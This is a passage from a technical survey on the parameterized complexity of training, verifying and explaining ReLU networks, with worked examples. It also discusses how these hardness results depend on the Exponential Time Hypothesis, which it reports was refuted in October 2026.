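Froese and Hertrich found that training is FPT in d + k if the network has one output, every output weight is 1, so that it computes a convex function, and the fit must be exact. The network max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) fits the training data from the first section exactly, since it is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

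The algorithm assigns each example to one of 2^k pieces, where a piece is the set I of the k neurons that are on. Each assignment adds linear constraints on the unknown weights and biases. At that example, the neurons in I must have sums of at least 0, the others must have sums of at most 0, and the sums in I must add up to the label. Trying every combination of assignments for m examples would take 2^(km) steps, but convexity lets the algorithm assign most examples without branching.

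At any input, the total over any set of neurons is at most the network's output, since the output adds up exactly the positive sums. For every unassigned example and every piece, a linear program finds the smallest total μ that the earlier assignments allow. There are three possible outcomes:

- If μ is greater than the label, no network in this branch fits the example, so the algorithm abandons the branch.
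- If μ equals the label, the example can join that piece without branching.
- If μ is less than the label for every piece, the algorithm picks an unassigned example and tries all 2^k pieces for it.

For instance, suppose there is one input and the examples at x = 1 and x = 3, with labels 1 and 3, are already on the same piece. The piece then has the value 2 at x = 2. An example there with label 2 joins the piece automatically, while one with label 1.5 ends the branch.

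In the third case, assigning the example forces a total that could previously be smaller than the label to equal it. This lowers the dimension of the set of possible weights by at least one. The dimension starts at k(d + 1), so no branch involves more than k(d + 1) + 1 such choices, and the running time is 2^(O(k²d)) · poly(N). With two inputs and two neurons, there are at most 4^7 = 16,384 branches, regardless of the number of examples.

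The same method works if every output weight is −1. With mixed signs, the sum of a set of neurons can exceed the output, so μ no longer excludes anything. The exact fit also matters, because a single ReLU is convex, yet training it with positive error is W[1]-hard in d.

### One outgoing connection per hidden neuron

Brand and colleagues extend the exact algorithm to deeper networks and several outputs. Their condition is that every hidden neuron has exactly one outgoing connection. Inputs can still feed any number of neurons. Each output neuron then sits at the end of its own tree of hidden neurons, and the neurons may use ReLUs or no activation function at all. If s is the number of hidden and output neurons together, training to the smallest squared error takes

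m^(O(d · s · 2^s)) · poly(N)

time, which is polynomial for fixed d and s. The algorithm has three stages:

1. Choose 1 or −1 for the weight of every connection that does not start at an input. These two values are enough, by the same rescaling as for one hidden layer, because each hidden neuron has a single outgoing connection.
2. Going from the inputs towards the outputs, choose the examples at which each neuron is on. In the first layer, a hyperplane separates them from the rest. For a deeper neuron, group the examples by which earlier neurons are on. Within each group the neuron receives one affine function of the input, so a hyperplane splits that group. With at most 2^s groups, there are m^(O(d · 2^s)) possibilities per neuron.
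3. Only the first-layer weights and the biases are still unknown, and the outputs depend on them linearly. A convex quadratic program finds the best values.

The condition excludes fully connected networks with two outputs, for which training is ∃ℝ-complete if their size is unlimited. A neuron with two outgoing connections would keep one unknown output weight after the first stage, and the problem in the third stage would no longer be convex.

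Brand and colleagues also repair a gap in the original algorithm for one hidden layer. Arora and colleagues argue that hyperplanes can split the examples in at most 2 · C(m, d) ways. For three points in three dimensions, this bound is 2, but hyperplanes can produce all eight splits if the points do not lie on a line. A bound on the number of splits also does not provide a way to list them. The new proof shows how to list them in m^(O(d)) time. For each split, it identifies a separating hyperplane by a small set of examples that limit how far the hyperplane can move, and it then tries all such sets.

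Any other ReLU architecture can be enlarged to meet the condition. Working backward from the last hidden layer, Brand and colleagues replace each neuron that has several outgoing connections with one copy per connection. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, the second hidden layer stays the same and the first grows from three neurons to nine. The depth does not change. The enlarged network can compute everything the original can, so its smallest training error is no higher. It may be lower, because training can give the copies different weights, but the trained network then no longer fits the original architecture. The extra freedom might also increase the error on new data.

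The running times are of theoretical interest only, because the product d · s · 2^s in the exponent is already 48 for a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output.

Brand and colleagues describe training arbitrary ReLU architectures of constant size, without enlarging them, as a major open problem. The decision version, however, appears to have a polynomial-time algorithm. For each example, a neuron's weighted sum is one of at most 2^s polynomials in the weights and biases, depending on which earlier neurons are on. Because a fixed architecture has a fixed number of these unknowns, standard methods from real algebraic geometry can list, in polynomial time, all combinations of signs that the polynomials take. For each combination, the total squared error is a polynomial, and the same methods decide whether it can be at most γ. Brand and colleagues use a similar argument for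 constant-size networks without ReLUs. An algorithm that outputs optimal weights would also have to handle irrational numbers and cases where the error approaches its lowest value without reaching it.

### Weights from a small set of integers

Ganian, Sommer and Sorge (2026, *Tractability via Low Dimensionality*) know of no non-trivial parameter that makes training with real weights FPT in general. They obtain FPT results for quantized networks, where all weights, biases, data and neuron outputs come from a fixed finite set of integers, such as {−1, 0, 1, 2}. They measure error as the number of examples the network gets wrong.

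Quantized training is FPT in the number of inputs, the width and either the number of outputs or the permitted error, taken together, with no limit on the depth. If each of three inputs can take four values, there are only 4³ = 64 different input vectors, however many examples there are. Ganian and colleagues prove that if an exact fit exists, so does one in which the number of non-zero weights entering each neuron is bounded by a function of the number of different input vectors. Partial sums therefore stay small, and the algorithm can work through the network piece by piece while storing only these sums. It also works if treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, replaces the width.

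Without some of these bounds, the problem is hard:

- With unlimited inputs, it is NP-hard for a single output neuron and no hidden neurons.
- With unlimited width and unlimited outputs, it is NP-hard to decide whether an exact fit exists, even for two inputs, one hidden layer and just three examples. The bound on the width is therefore necessary when the permitted error replaces the number of outputs.
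- With unlimited outputs and no bound on the error, it is W[2]-hard in the number of inputs, even without hidden neurons.

If the numbers of inputs and outputs are both bounded, it is open whether the bound on the width is needed.

### Recognising a stationary point

In practice, training usually stops at weights that no small step seems to improve. Checking whether given weights are such a point looks easier than finding the best weights. If the loss is smooth, one computes the gradient and checks whether it is zero. With ReLUs, the weights may lie on a boundary between regions with different gradients, and there are two common definitions of a stationary point:

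- A point is Fréchet stationary if the loss does not decrease in any direction, to first order. For a continuous piecewise affine function, this means that the point is a local minimum.
- A point is Clarke stationary if some weighted average of the gradients of the surrounding regions is zero.

At x = 0, the function |x| meets both definitions. The function −|x| has gradient 1 to the left of 0 and −1 to the right, so 0 is a Clarke stationary point even though it is a maximum.

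*Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) studies both tests with the dimension of the space as the parameter. In training, this dimension is the number of trainable weights and biases, not the number of inputs. A network with ten inputs and five hidden neurons already has 55 weights and biases in its hidden layer.

For a function given as a maximum of minima of affine functions, testing whether a point is Fréchet stationary or Clarke stationary takes N^(O(p)) time, where p is the dimension, so both tests are in XP. Neither is FPT in p unless FPT = W[1]. It is W[1]-hard to decide whether a point is not Fréchet stationary, which one descent direction would prove, and whether a point is Clarke stationary, which a few gradients would prove. Both problems remain W[1]-hard if the test tolerates a fixed distance ε from stationarity,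 with ε < ½ in the Clarke case. Ye also proves this hardness for the training losses of some shallow convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to different parts of their input.

A single ReLU without a bias shows how local minimality relates to verification. Suppose that every label is 0 or 1, the loss is the absolute error, and all weights are zero. For a small change u in the weights, an example x with label 1 has the error 1 − max(0, u·x), and one with label 0 has the error max(0, u·x). The total loss therefore changes by

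(sum of max(0, u·x) over examples with label 0) − (sum of max(0, u·x) over examples with label 1).

The negative of this is a 2-layer network without biases whose input is u and whose weight vectors are the examples. The zero weights are a local minimum exactly when that network is never positive. Every 2-layer network without biases arises this way, so even testing whether the zero weights are a local minimum is as hard as positivity, and it is not FPT in d unless FPT = W[1].

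For example, let (1, 0) and (0, 1) have label 1 and let (1, 1) have label 0. The corresponding network is max(0, u₁) + max(0, u₂) − max(0, u₁ + u₂), which is positive at (1, −1). Moving the weights from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1) lowers the loss from 2 to 1.9, so the zero weights are not a local minimum.

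## Explaining decisions and finding circuits under bounds on depth and width

Explaining why a trained network made a particular decision can be NP-hard even with two hidden neurons if the features can only be 0 or 1, whereas exact verification over real inputs is tractable for networks with few neurons. Bounding the depth alone doesn't help with explanation either, but bounding the width does if the weights are small whole numbers, as in binarized networks.

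### Four queries on one small network

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, use the function "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃" to show that ReLU networks can do the work of logical formulas. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute it:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, 1 − x₃) − ½.

As in the first section, the decision is 1 if f(x) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. It is 1 at five of the eight inputs, namely (1, 1, 1) and the four inputs with x₃ = 0. Three queries about the decision at (1, 1, 1) have short answers:

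- The smallest change that flips the decision has size 1, because the decision at (0, 1, 1) is 0.
- The smallest sufficient reason is {x₁, x₂}. If both features are 1, the decision is 1 whatever x₃ is, and no single feature guarantees this.
- Counting completions means fixing some features and counting the ways to fill in the others that give the decision 1. With x₁ = 1 fixed, three of the four completions do so. With x₃ = 1 fixed, only one does.

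SHAP values (short for Shapley additive explanations) divide the credit for a decision among the features. Let v(S) be the average decision when the features in S keep their values and the others are random. In this example, each random feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives the following averages:

| S | none | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
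| v(S) | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Now fix the features one after another and record how much each one changes the average. In the order x₁, x₂, x₃ the changes are 1/8, 1/4 and 0. In the order x₃, x₁, x₂ they are −3/8 for x₃, 1/4 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. The SHAP value of a feature is its average change over all orders. With d features, this is

φᵢ = the sum over all sets S without i of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

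Here the values are 7/24 for x₁, 7/24 for x₂ and −5/24 for x₃. They add up to 3/8, which is the actual decision (1) minus the average decision (5/8). The value for x₃ is negative because x₃ = 1 makes a decision of 1 less likely.

A sufficient reason has to guarantee the decision, which often makes it long. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore ask for the smallest set of features that fixes the decision with probability at least δ. In the example, the single feature x₁ is enough for δ = ¾. This relaxed problem is still very hard. For every δ in [½, 1), it is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP algorithm can solve if it can also check in one step whether most assignments satisfy a formula.

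In practice, one can estimate such probabilities by sampling, which fails only when the true probability is very close to δ. But Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set within a factor of d^(1−α) for any α > 0, even if it may answer either way in these borderline cases. With d = 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500, while returning all the features already achieves a factor of 1,000.

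### From no hidden layer to one

Barceló and colleagues determined the complexity of the queries when nothing bounds the network:

| Query | No hidden layer | Any number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | #P-complete |

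Without hidden layers, the decision depends on one weighted sum, so an algorithm can sort the features by importance. For an input with decision 1, a feature's importance is the amount by which flipping it lowers the sum. For example, with weights 3, −5 and −2, no bias, and the input (1, 0, 1), the sum is 1 and the importances are 3, 5 and −2. Flipping the most important feature, x₂, lowers the sum to −4 and changes the decision. To find a smallest sufficient reason, the algorithm fixes features in order of decreasing importance until the remaining ones cannot change the decision. Fixing only x₂ = 0 is not enough, since the sum could still fall to −2. Fixing x₁ = 1 as well guarantees a sum of at least 1.

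Counting completions is hard even for this simple model, but only when the weights are large. For small integer weights, the table of sums that makes Subset Sum easy also works here, if it records how many partial inputs give each sum. For large weights, the table can still be used to approximate the count within any relative error in polynomial time. With hidden layers, counting remains #P-complete even for small weights, and an efficient approximation would give every NP problem an efficient randomised algorithm.

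One hidden layer is enough to make the smallest-change query NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues reduce from Vertex Cover by translating a formula into a network. A compact version of the reduction has one feature for each vertex and one hidden neuron for each edge:

f(x) = −(the sum of max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v) over all edges between u and v).

The decision is 1 exactly when the vertices with value 1 touch every edge. When every feature is 0, the smallest set of features whose change flips the decision is therefore a smallest vertex cover.

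Replacing the edges with the clauses of a 3-SAT formula gives a network whose decision is 1 exactly when the input satisfies the formula. Counting completions is then the same as counting satisfying assignments. If the decision at some input is 0, the empty set is a sufficient reason for it exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. So deciding whether a sufficient reason of size 0 exists is coNP-hard, and restricting the search to short reasons does not make it tractable.

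A small neuron count doesn't help either, as a reduction from Subset Sum shows. (It is elementary and not taken from these papers.) For weights a₁, …, a_d and a target T > 0, let

f(x) = −max(0, a·x − T) − max(0, T − a·x) = −|a·x − T|.

The decision is 1 exactly when the chosen weights add up to T. The decision is 0 at the all-zero input, so determining whether any change to that input flips the decision solves Subset Sum. The smallest-change query is therefore NP-hard with one hidden layer of two neurons. With 0/1 features, the linear programs in the verification algorithm become integer programs, which are NP-hard to solve in general.

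### The smallest change and majority gates

If at most s features may change, an algorithm can flip every set of up to s features and evaluate the network each time. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that this puts the query in XP for any model that takes polynomial time to evaluate. For 100 features, there are 166,750 non-empty sets of at most 3 features and about 19 trillion of at most 10.

An FPT algorithm in s is unlikely, even for one hidden layer. We can replace the edge neurons in the Vertex Cover network with one neuron for each vertex v. This neuron computes max(0, 1 − S), where S is the sum of the features for v and its neighbours. The decision is then 1 exactly when the chosen vertices form a dominating set. Dominating Set is W[2]-hard, so the smallest-change query is W[2]-hard in s for 2-layer networks.

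Networks with more layers can compute formulas with more levels, as in the proof that verification is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in d. The features here are 0 or 1, so the network needs no layer to decode them, which makes the smallest-change query W[ℓ]-hard in s for every even ℓ. Barceló and colleagues instead study the effect of depth with a related hierarchy, whose circuits consist only of majority gates.

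A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its incoming wires carry a 1. The class W(Maj)[t] is defined like W[t], but with majority gates in place of AND, OR and NOT gates. Barceló and colleagues consider networks in which the number of digits of each weight and bias is at most logarithmic in the number of neurons. They prove that, for every t ≥ 1, the smallest-change query for such networks with 3t + 3 layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7].

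The hardness proof replaces each majority gate with two ReLU neurons. If z of its n wires carry a 1, the gate's output is

max(0, z − ⌊n/2⌋) − max(0, z − ⌊n/2⌋ − 1).

For n = 5, this is 0 when z is at most 2 and 1 when z is at least 3. The network has as many layers as the circuit has levels. However, a circuit in the definition of W(Maj)[t] can have more than t levels, because only large gates count towards t. A path through it contains at most t large gates, with at most t + 1 groups of small gates before, between and after them. Barceló and colleagues rewrite each group as an OR of ANDs, which takes two levels of majority gates. With one new output gate, the total is t + 2(t + 1) + 1 = 3t + 3 levels.

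The proof of membership turns the network back into a circuit. Once all weights are whole numbers, a neuron's weighted sum z is a whole number too, and max(0, z) is the number of true statements among z ≥ 1, z ≥ 2, …, z ≥ S, where S is the largest value that can occur. So S threshold neurons can replace one ReLU neuron. The weights have to be short to limit S. For a fixed number of layers, weights of logarithmic length keep S polynomial, whereas a single 30-digit weight could require about 10^30 threshold neurons. The rest of the conversion adds four levels, so the query for ℓ layers belongs to W(Maj)[ℓ + 4].

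The query therefore belongs to W(Maj)[10] for networks with 6 layers and is W(Maj)[11]-hard for networks with 36 layers. If all classes of this hierarchy differ, the query is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6. In general, the proof separates 3t + 3 layers from 9t + 27. The bound for ℓ layers also separates 2 layers from 24, since the query belongs to W(Maj)[6] for 2 layers and is W(Maj)[7]-hard for 24.

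Barceló and colleagues take this as theoretical evidence that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones, but it is weak evidence about networks in use. It does not distinguish 6 layers from 12, because the W[2]-hardness for one hidden layer means that the query is probably not FPT at any of these depths, and trying all sets of s features takes about the same time for shallow and deep networks of the same size. The result also compares the hardest networks of each depth, and does not account for the many more neurons a shallow network may need to do the same job as a given deep one. Barceló and colleagues also caution that most definitions of interpretability depend on human judgement, which their measure leaves out.

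### Counters and SHAP values in binarized networks

In a binarized network, every weight is −1 or 1, and so is every neuron's output. Such a neuron is on exactly when at least R of its inputs match the signs of their weights, where the threshold R depends on its bias and similar constants. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, determine how the complexity of exact SHAP values depends on the shape of these networks:

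| Bounded quantity | Complexity of SHAP values |
|---|---|
| depth | NP-hard with one hidden layer |
| width w | XP |
| width w and largest threshold R | FPT |

Computing SHAP values is #P-hard even for binarized networks with one hidden layer, because these networks can represent any AND of clauses, and the problem is #P-hard for such formulas.

The algorithm for bounded width reads the features one at a time. It keeps a counter for each neuron in the first hidden layer, which records how many features so far match that neuron's weights. The counter stops at R, because further matches make no difference. Take three features, where the value 0 stands for −1, and two hidden neurons with threshold 2. Neuron A has the weights 1, 1, 1 and neuron B has the weights 1, −1, −1. The table lists the possible counter values (A, B), each followed by the number of partial inputs that produce it:

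| Features read | Counter values |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0): 1 |
| x₁ | (0, 0): 1; (1, 1): 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | (0, 1): 1; (1, 0): 1; (1, 2): 1; (2, 1): 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | (0, 2): 1; (1, 1): 2; (1, 2): 1; (2, 0): 1; (2, 1): 1; (2, 2): 2 |

If the output neuron is on only when A and B are both on, the decision is 1 for the two inputs that end at (2, 2), which are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The algorithm counts them without listing all eight inputs. That saves no work in this small example, but w counters have at most (R + 1)^w combinations, however many features there are. With three neurons and R = 9, the limit is 1,000 combinations for either 10 or 10,000 features.

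Once the algorithm has processed the last feature, the counters determine the outputs of the first hidden layer, so it can evaluate the remaining layers once for each combination of counter values. Depth therefore adds only a polynomial factor. If R is unbounded, it can be as large as the number of features d, and the number of combinations grows like d^w. SHAP is therefore in XP for width alone and FPT for width and R together. Marzouk and colleagues call a small R a form of sparsity, although a neuron with a small threshold can still be connected to every feature.

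SHAP values require an average over all sets S as well as over random inputs. The algorithm therefore considers two cases for each feature, one where the feature is in S and keeps its value, and one where it is not in S and takes a random value. Besides the counters, the table records the number of features in S, since the weight of S in the SHAP formula depends only on its size. At the end, the table gives the average decision over all sets of each size, once with feature i fixed and once with it random.

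Marzouk and colleagues express this calculation as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays with one array for each feature. Each array describes how the feature's value changes the state, here the set of counters. They build the chain by merging the network's layers from the output backwards, in R^w · poly(N) time. Further arrays encode the choice between the actual value and a random one, and the weights of the sets S. Once the chain is built, many parallel processors can multiply neighbouring arrays in pairs in polylogarithmic time. The random features can be independent, come from a data set, or follow any distribution that is itself a tensor train.

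The same counters can be used to find the smallest change if the table stores the fewest flips that lead to each combination. The method extends to ReLU networks with small integer weights in the first layer by replacing the counters with weighted sums. If no weight exceeds C in absolute value, w sums have at most (2dC + 1)^w combinations. For 0/1 features and first-layer integer weights of polynomial magnitude, finding the smallest change and counting completions are therefore in XP when parameterized by the width of the first hidden layer, regardless of depth.

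This method needs both restrictions. With long weights, the sums can take exponentially many values, as in the two-neuron Subset Sum network. According to Marzouk and colleagues, computing SHAP values for binary features is intractable even for a single ordinary neuron with a sigmoid output. With real-valued inputs, a single number can encode an entire truth assignment, which is why verification is NP-complete at width 4.

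### Boolean circuits with few majority gates

Ordyniak and colleagues prove that, for Boolean circuits with a constant number of majority gates, finding smallest abductive explanations (sufficient reasons) and smallest contrastive explanations is FPT in the circuit's rank-width, a measure of how complicated its connections are. In their definition, each majority gate has its own threshold and is on if at least that many of its inputs are on. They apply the theorem to decision trees, rule-based models and ensembles of these, but not to neural networks. In the ensembles, a majority gate counts the votes.

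The theorem does cover binarized networks with a fixed number of hidden neurons. A binarized neuron is such a majority gate, with a NOT gate on each input whose weight is −1, so a binarized network with k hidden neurons and one output becomes a circuit with k + 1 majority gates. Removing these gates leaves only the features, each joined to at most its own NOT gate, so the rank-width is bounded by a function of k. For every fixed k, the theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient reason, a problem that is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for general networks.

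A direct argument shows that bounding the width w alone is enough. Two features are interchangeable if they have the same weights into the first hidden layer and the same value in the given input, so only the number of features of each kind in a sufficient reason matters. There are at most 2^(w+1) kinds, which leaves at most (d + 1)^(2^(w+1)) candidates, and the counters can check each one in polynomial time for fixed w. This places the problem in XP, but the method is impractical because the exponent is already 16 when w = 3.

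The theorem does not cover ReLU networks in general, because a ReLU neuron can output numbers other than 0 and 1. Barceló and colleagues' conversion replaces each ReLU neuron with S threshold neurons, and S can grow with the network even if the number of ReLU neurons is constant. For long weights, the Subset Sum reduction rules out any similar theorem unless P = NP.

### Finding a circuit inside a network

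An explanation can also refer to the network's neurons instead of its input features. Researchers in inner interpretability look for small groups of neurons, called circuits, that produce a particular behaviour. These are unrelated to the Boolean circuits above. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines many versions of this search and determines their complexity.

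The simplest version of the problem is to determine, given a network, one input vector and a number u, whether some circuit with at most u neurons gives the same decision on that vector as the whole network. The circuit must contain all input and output neurons and keep every connection between its neurons.

The proof that this is NP-hard is a reduction from Clique. For a graph and a clique size p, the network has one input, set to 1. The first hidden layer has a neuron for each vertex, which passes the 1 on. The second has a neuron for each edge, which computes max(0, a + b − 1) from the outputs a and b of its two vertex neurons. This is 1 if the circuit contains both vertex neurons and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up the edge neurons' outputs and subtracts p(p − 1)/2 − 1, and the decision is 1 if the result is positive. The limit u is p(p − 1)/2 + p + 2.

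For example, if the graph has four vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, and p = 3, then the network has ten neurons. Its output is 4 − 2 = 2, so the decision is 1. A circuit may have at most u = 8 neurons. The neurons for vertices 1, 2 and 3 and for the three edges between them, together with the input and output neurons, form a circuit of exactly eight. Its output is 3 − 2 = 1, so it gives the same decision. A circuit that uses the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 3–4 needs all four vertex neurons, so it has nine neurons, one more than the limit.

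In general, the output is positive only if at least p(p − 1)/2 edge neurons are on. That many edges have at least p endpoints, and the size limit allows only p vertex neurons. A circuit within the limit therefore exists exactly when some p vertices are all joined to one another.

The network in this reduction always has three layers, one input, one output and weights of 0 or 1. Its largest bias depends only on p, as do the depth, width and neuron count of the circuit. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even when the parameter combines all these quantities. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the problem remains hard for shallow models, and the reduction shows that it also remains hard when looking only for small circuits. The network's width is unbounded in the reduction, because the hidden layers have one neuron for each vertex and each edge.

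However, Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem is FPT in the total number of neurons, and therefore in depth and width together. The number of hidden neurons, k, is enough as the parameter, since every circuit must keep the inputs and outputs. An algorithm can try all 2^k circuits, evaluating each once, which takes about a million evaluations for 20 hidden neurons. If the circuit has to agree with the network on every 0/1 input, the same method takes up to 2^(k+d) evaluations, so the number of inputs, d, must also be small.

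Adolfi and colleagues also found that many circuit queries are hard to approximate. They note that heuristics may find circuits more easily in a highly redundant network, but that different circuits can then be competing explanations of the same behaviour.

Finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest query, and it is tractable. Such a circuit need not be the smallest, but it gives the right decision and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes that decision. If removing all the hidden neurons changes the network's decision, an algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit by removing them in a fixed order. At some point, removing a single neuron changes the decision, and binary search finds such a point with about ten evaluations for 1,000 neurons.

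In the Clique example, suppose the order begins with the neurons for the edges 1–2 and 1–3. After the first removal, the output is 3 − 2 = 1 and the decision is still 1. After the second, the output is 0 and the decision changes. The algorithm therefore returns the nine neurons that remain after the first removal and identifies the neuron for edge 1–3 as critical. This circuit has one more neuron than the smallest circuit because it still contains vertex 4 and its edge.

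## How far the hardness results depend on their assumptions

Most hardness results for ReLU networks assume that some older problem, such as 3-SAT or Clique, has no fast algorithm. In the table, o(d) stands for any function that grows more slowly than d, such as √d.

| Assumption | What it rules out | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | polynomial time | positivity with one hidden layer, or with one input and width 4; training with two inputs | open |
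| FPT ≠ W[1] | time f(d) · N^c | positivity with one hidden layer; training a single ReLU | open |
| NP ≠ ∃ℝ | certificates of polynomial length | training with two outputs | open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | time f(d) · N^(o(d)) | positivity with one hidden layer; training a single ReLU | false |

Bottesch (2018), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, arranges three of these assumptions in a chain: ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP. The second implication holds because, if P = NP, every problem in the W-hierarchy is fixed-parameter tractable, so W[1] = FPT. No one has proved the converse, so a W[1]-hardness result rests on a stronger assumption than an NP-hardness result.

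### The refutation of ETH

Trying every assignment for a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes about 2^n steps. Better algorithms lower the base, and in 2006 the best deterministic one took about 1.473^n steps, or 2^(0.56n). Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured in 1999 that such improvements have a limit. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

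On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, explains that the algorithm works for every fixed clause length and even counts the satisfying assignments. The proof in the proof checker Lean covers a slightly weaker bound, which also refutes ETH. An internal Claude model had found another subexponential algorithm on October 16 without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

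The new exponent is n times a factor that shrinks very slowly to zero as n grows. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant in the O, the factor is 1 for n = 2^16, about 0.66 for n = 2^100 and about 0.13 for n = 2^10,000.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm saves any work. On every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, the algorithm performs an exhaustive search. (For the simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables.) The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so nobody can write down a formula that this algorithm solves faster than exhaustive search. The refutation removes a premise that many proofs rely on, but it does not speed up any practical verifier.

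### The optimality of enumeration

For a fixed depth, listing the linear regions solves positivity in N^(O(d)) time. Froese and colleagues showed that this is essentially optimal if ETH holds, because no algorithm could then run in N^(o(d)) time. They also proved the corresponding bound for depth, which rules out N^(o(ℓ)) time when the number of inputs is fixed. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier's 2021 paper on data dimensionality makes the same kind of claim for training, where the exact algorithm tries about m^d ways to split the examples.

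The hardness proofs for input dimension depend on ETH through the Clique problem. The reduction from 3-SAT to Clique divides a formula's q clauses into p groups of equal size. Each group has one vertex for every setting of its variables that satisfies all its clauses. A clause with three variables has seven satisfying settings, so a group has at most 7^(q/p) vertices. An edge joins two vertices from different groups if their settings agree on all shared variables. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the graph has a clique with one vertex from each group. With 30 clauses and ten groups, the graph has at most 10 · 7³ = 3,430 vertices.

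An algorithm that finds such a clique among n vertices in f(p) · n^(εp) time would solve 3-SAT in 7^(εq) time, apart from a factor that depends only on p. If the exponent of n is o(p), choosing a large enough p makes ε as small as desired. Sparsification reduces 3-SAT to formulas in which q is proportional to the number of variables, so such an algorithm would contradict ETH. The reduction from Multicolored Clique to positivity has d = p, and the one to training a single ReLU has d = 2p, so an N^(o(d)) algorithm for either problem would also contradict ETH.

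If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, 3-SAT has algorithms that take 7^(εq) time for every ε > 0. The reductions are still correct, but they no longer lead to a contradiction, so the optimality claims are unproven. Those claims may still be true, since nobody has found an algorithm for Clique whose exponent grows more slowly than p.

W[1]-hardness alone does not rule out a running time of, for example, N^(√d). For d = 16 and N = 1,000, that would be 10^12 steps, compared with 10^48 for an N^d algorithm. Before October 2026, ETH ruled out such an improvement.

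### FPT and W[1] without ETH

Grouping clauses also shows why ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], because an FPT algorithm for Clique would solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. Now that ETH is false, this implication no longer supports the belief that FPT ≠ W[1], and the question remains open.

The refutation does collapse a smaller class, M[1]. Chen and Grohe (2006), in *An Isomorphism between Subexponential and Parameterized Complexity Theory*, study miniaturization, the translation that defines M[1]. It pads a 3-SAT formula with n variables to length N and uses p = n / log N as the parameter. For example, a formula with 100 variables padded to length 2^20, about a million, has p = 5. Trying all assignments takes 2^n = N^p steps, so the padded problem is in XP.

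A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT makes the padded problem FPT, because its running time is at most 2^(n/p) = N once n is large enough. This threshold depends only on p, so the time for smaller formulas is bounded by a function of p. Conversely, if an algorithm solves the padded problem in f(p) · N^c time, we can pad any formula to length N = 2^(n/p) and solve it in f(p) · 2^(cn/p) time. Choosing a large enough p makes the exponent as small a fraction of n as desired.

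The padded problem is complete for M[1], so M[1] = FPT exactly when 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm for which one can compute how large n must be for any desired saving. (Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*, distinguish three versions of ETH that differ on such points.) OpenAI's explicit running time meets the computability condition, so M[1] is now known to equal FPT.

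M[1] is contained in W[1], but no one has proved the reverse. The natural approach is to write Clique as a 3-SAT formula. For a graph with 1,024 vertices and p = 10, ten bits identify a vertex, so a candidate clique takes 100 variables. This number, p · log n, is small enough for the padded problem. However, the formula also needs clauses to exclude pairs of vertices that are not neighbours. There can be up to about 47 million of these clauses, each with 20 literals (variables or their negations). Splitting one into clauses of three literals adds 17 variables, so the final formula can have hundreds of millions of variables. A subexponential algorithm could then take far longer than trying all 2^100 candidates.

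For formulas with unlimited clause length, the padded problem belongs to a larger class, M[2], which lies between W[1] and W[2]. So if an algorithm solved these formulas in time 2^(o(n)) multiplied by a polynomial in their length, and its savings were computable in the same sense, W[1] would equal FPT. The algorithms of October 2026 don't solve these formulas because they work only for a fixed clause length.

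The remaining evidence for FPT ≠ W[1] is less precise. Researchers have looked for an FPT algorithm for Clique for about three decades without success. Bottesch gives the same basic reason as for P ≠ NP, that nobody knows how to replace guessing a certificate with an efficient search. But proving the separation may be much harder than proving P ≠ NP. An algorithm can try all certificates of log N bits in polynomial time, so certificates of that length add no power. Cai, Chen, Downey and Fellows proved that FPT differs from W[P] only if certificates of h(N) · log N bits let polynomial-time algorithms solve more problems for every efficiently computable, non-decreasing and unbounded h, however slowly it grows. FPT ≠ W[1] is an even stronger statement, because W[1] is contained in W[P].

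If someone found an FPT algorithm for Clique, the hardness results for deeper networks could still hold, because they depend on higher levels of the W-hierarchy.

### Replacement assumptions

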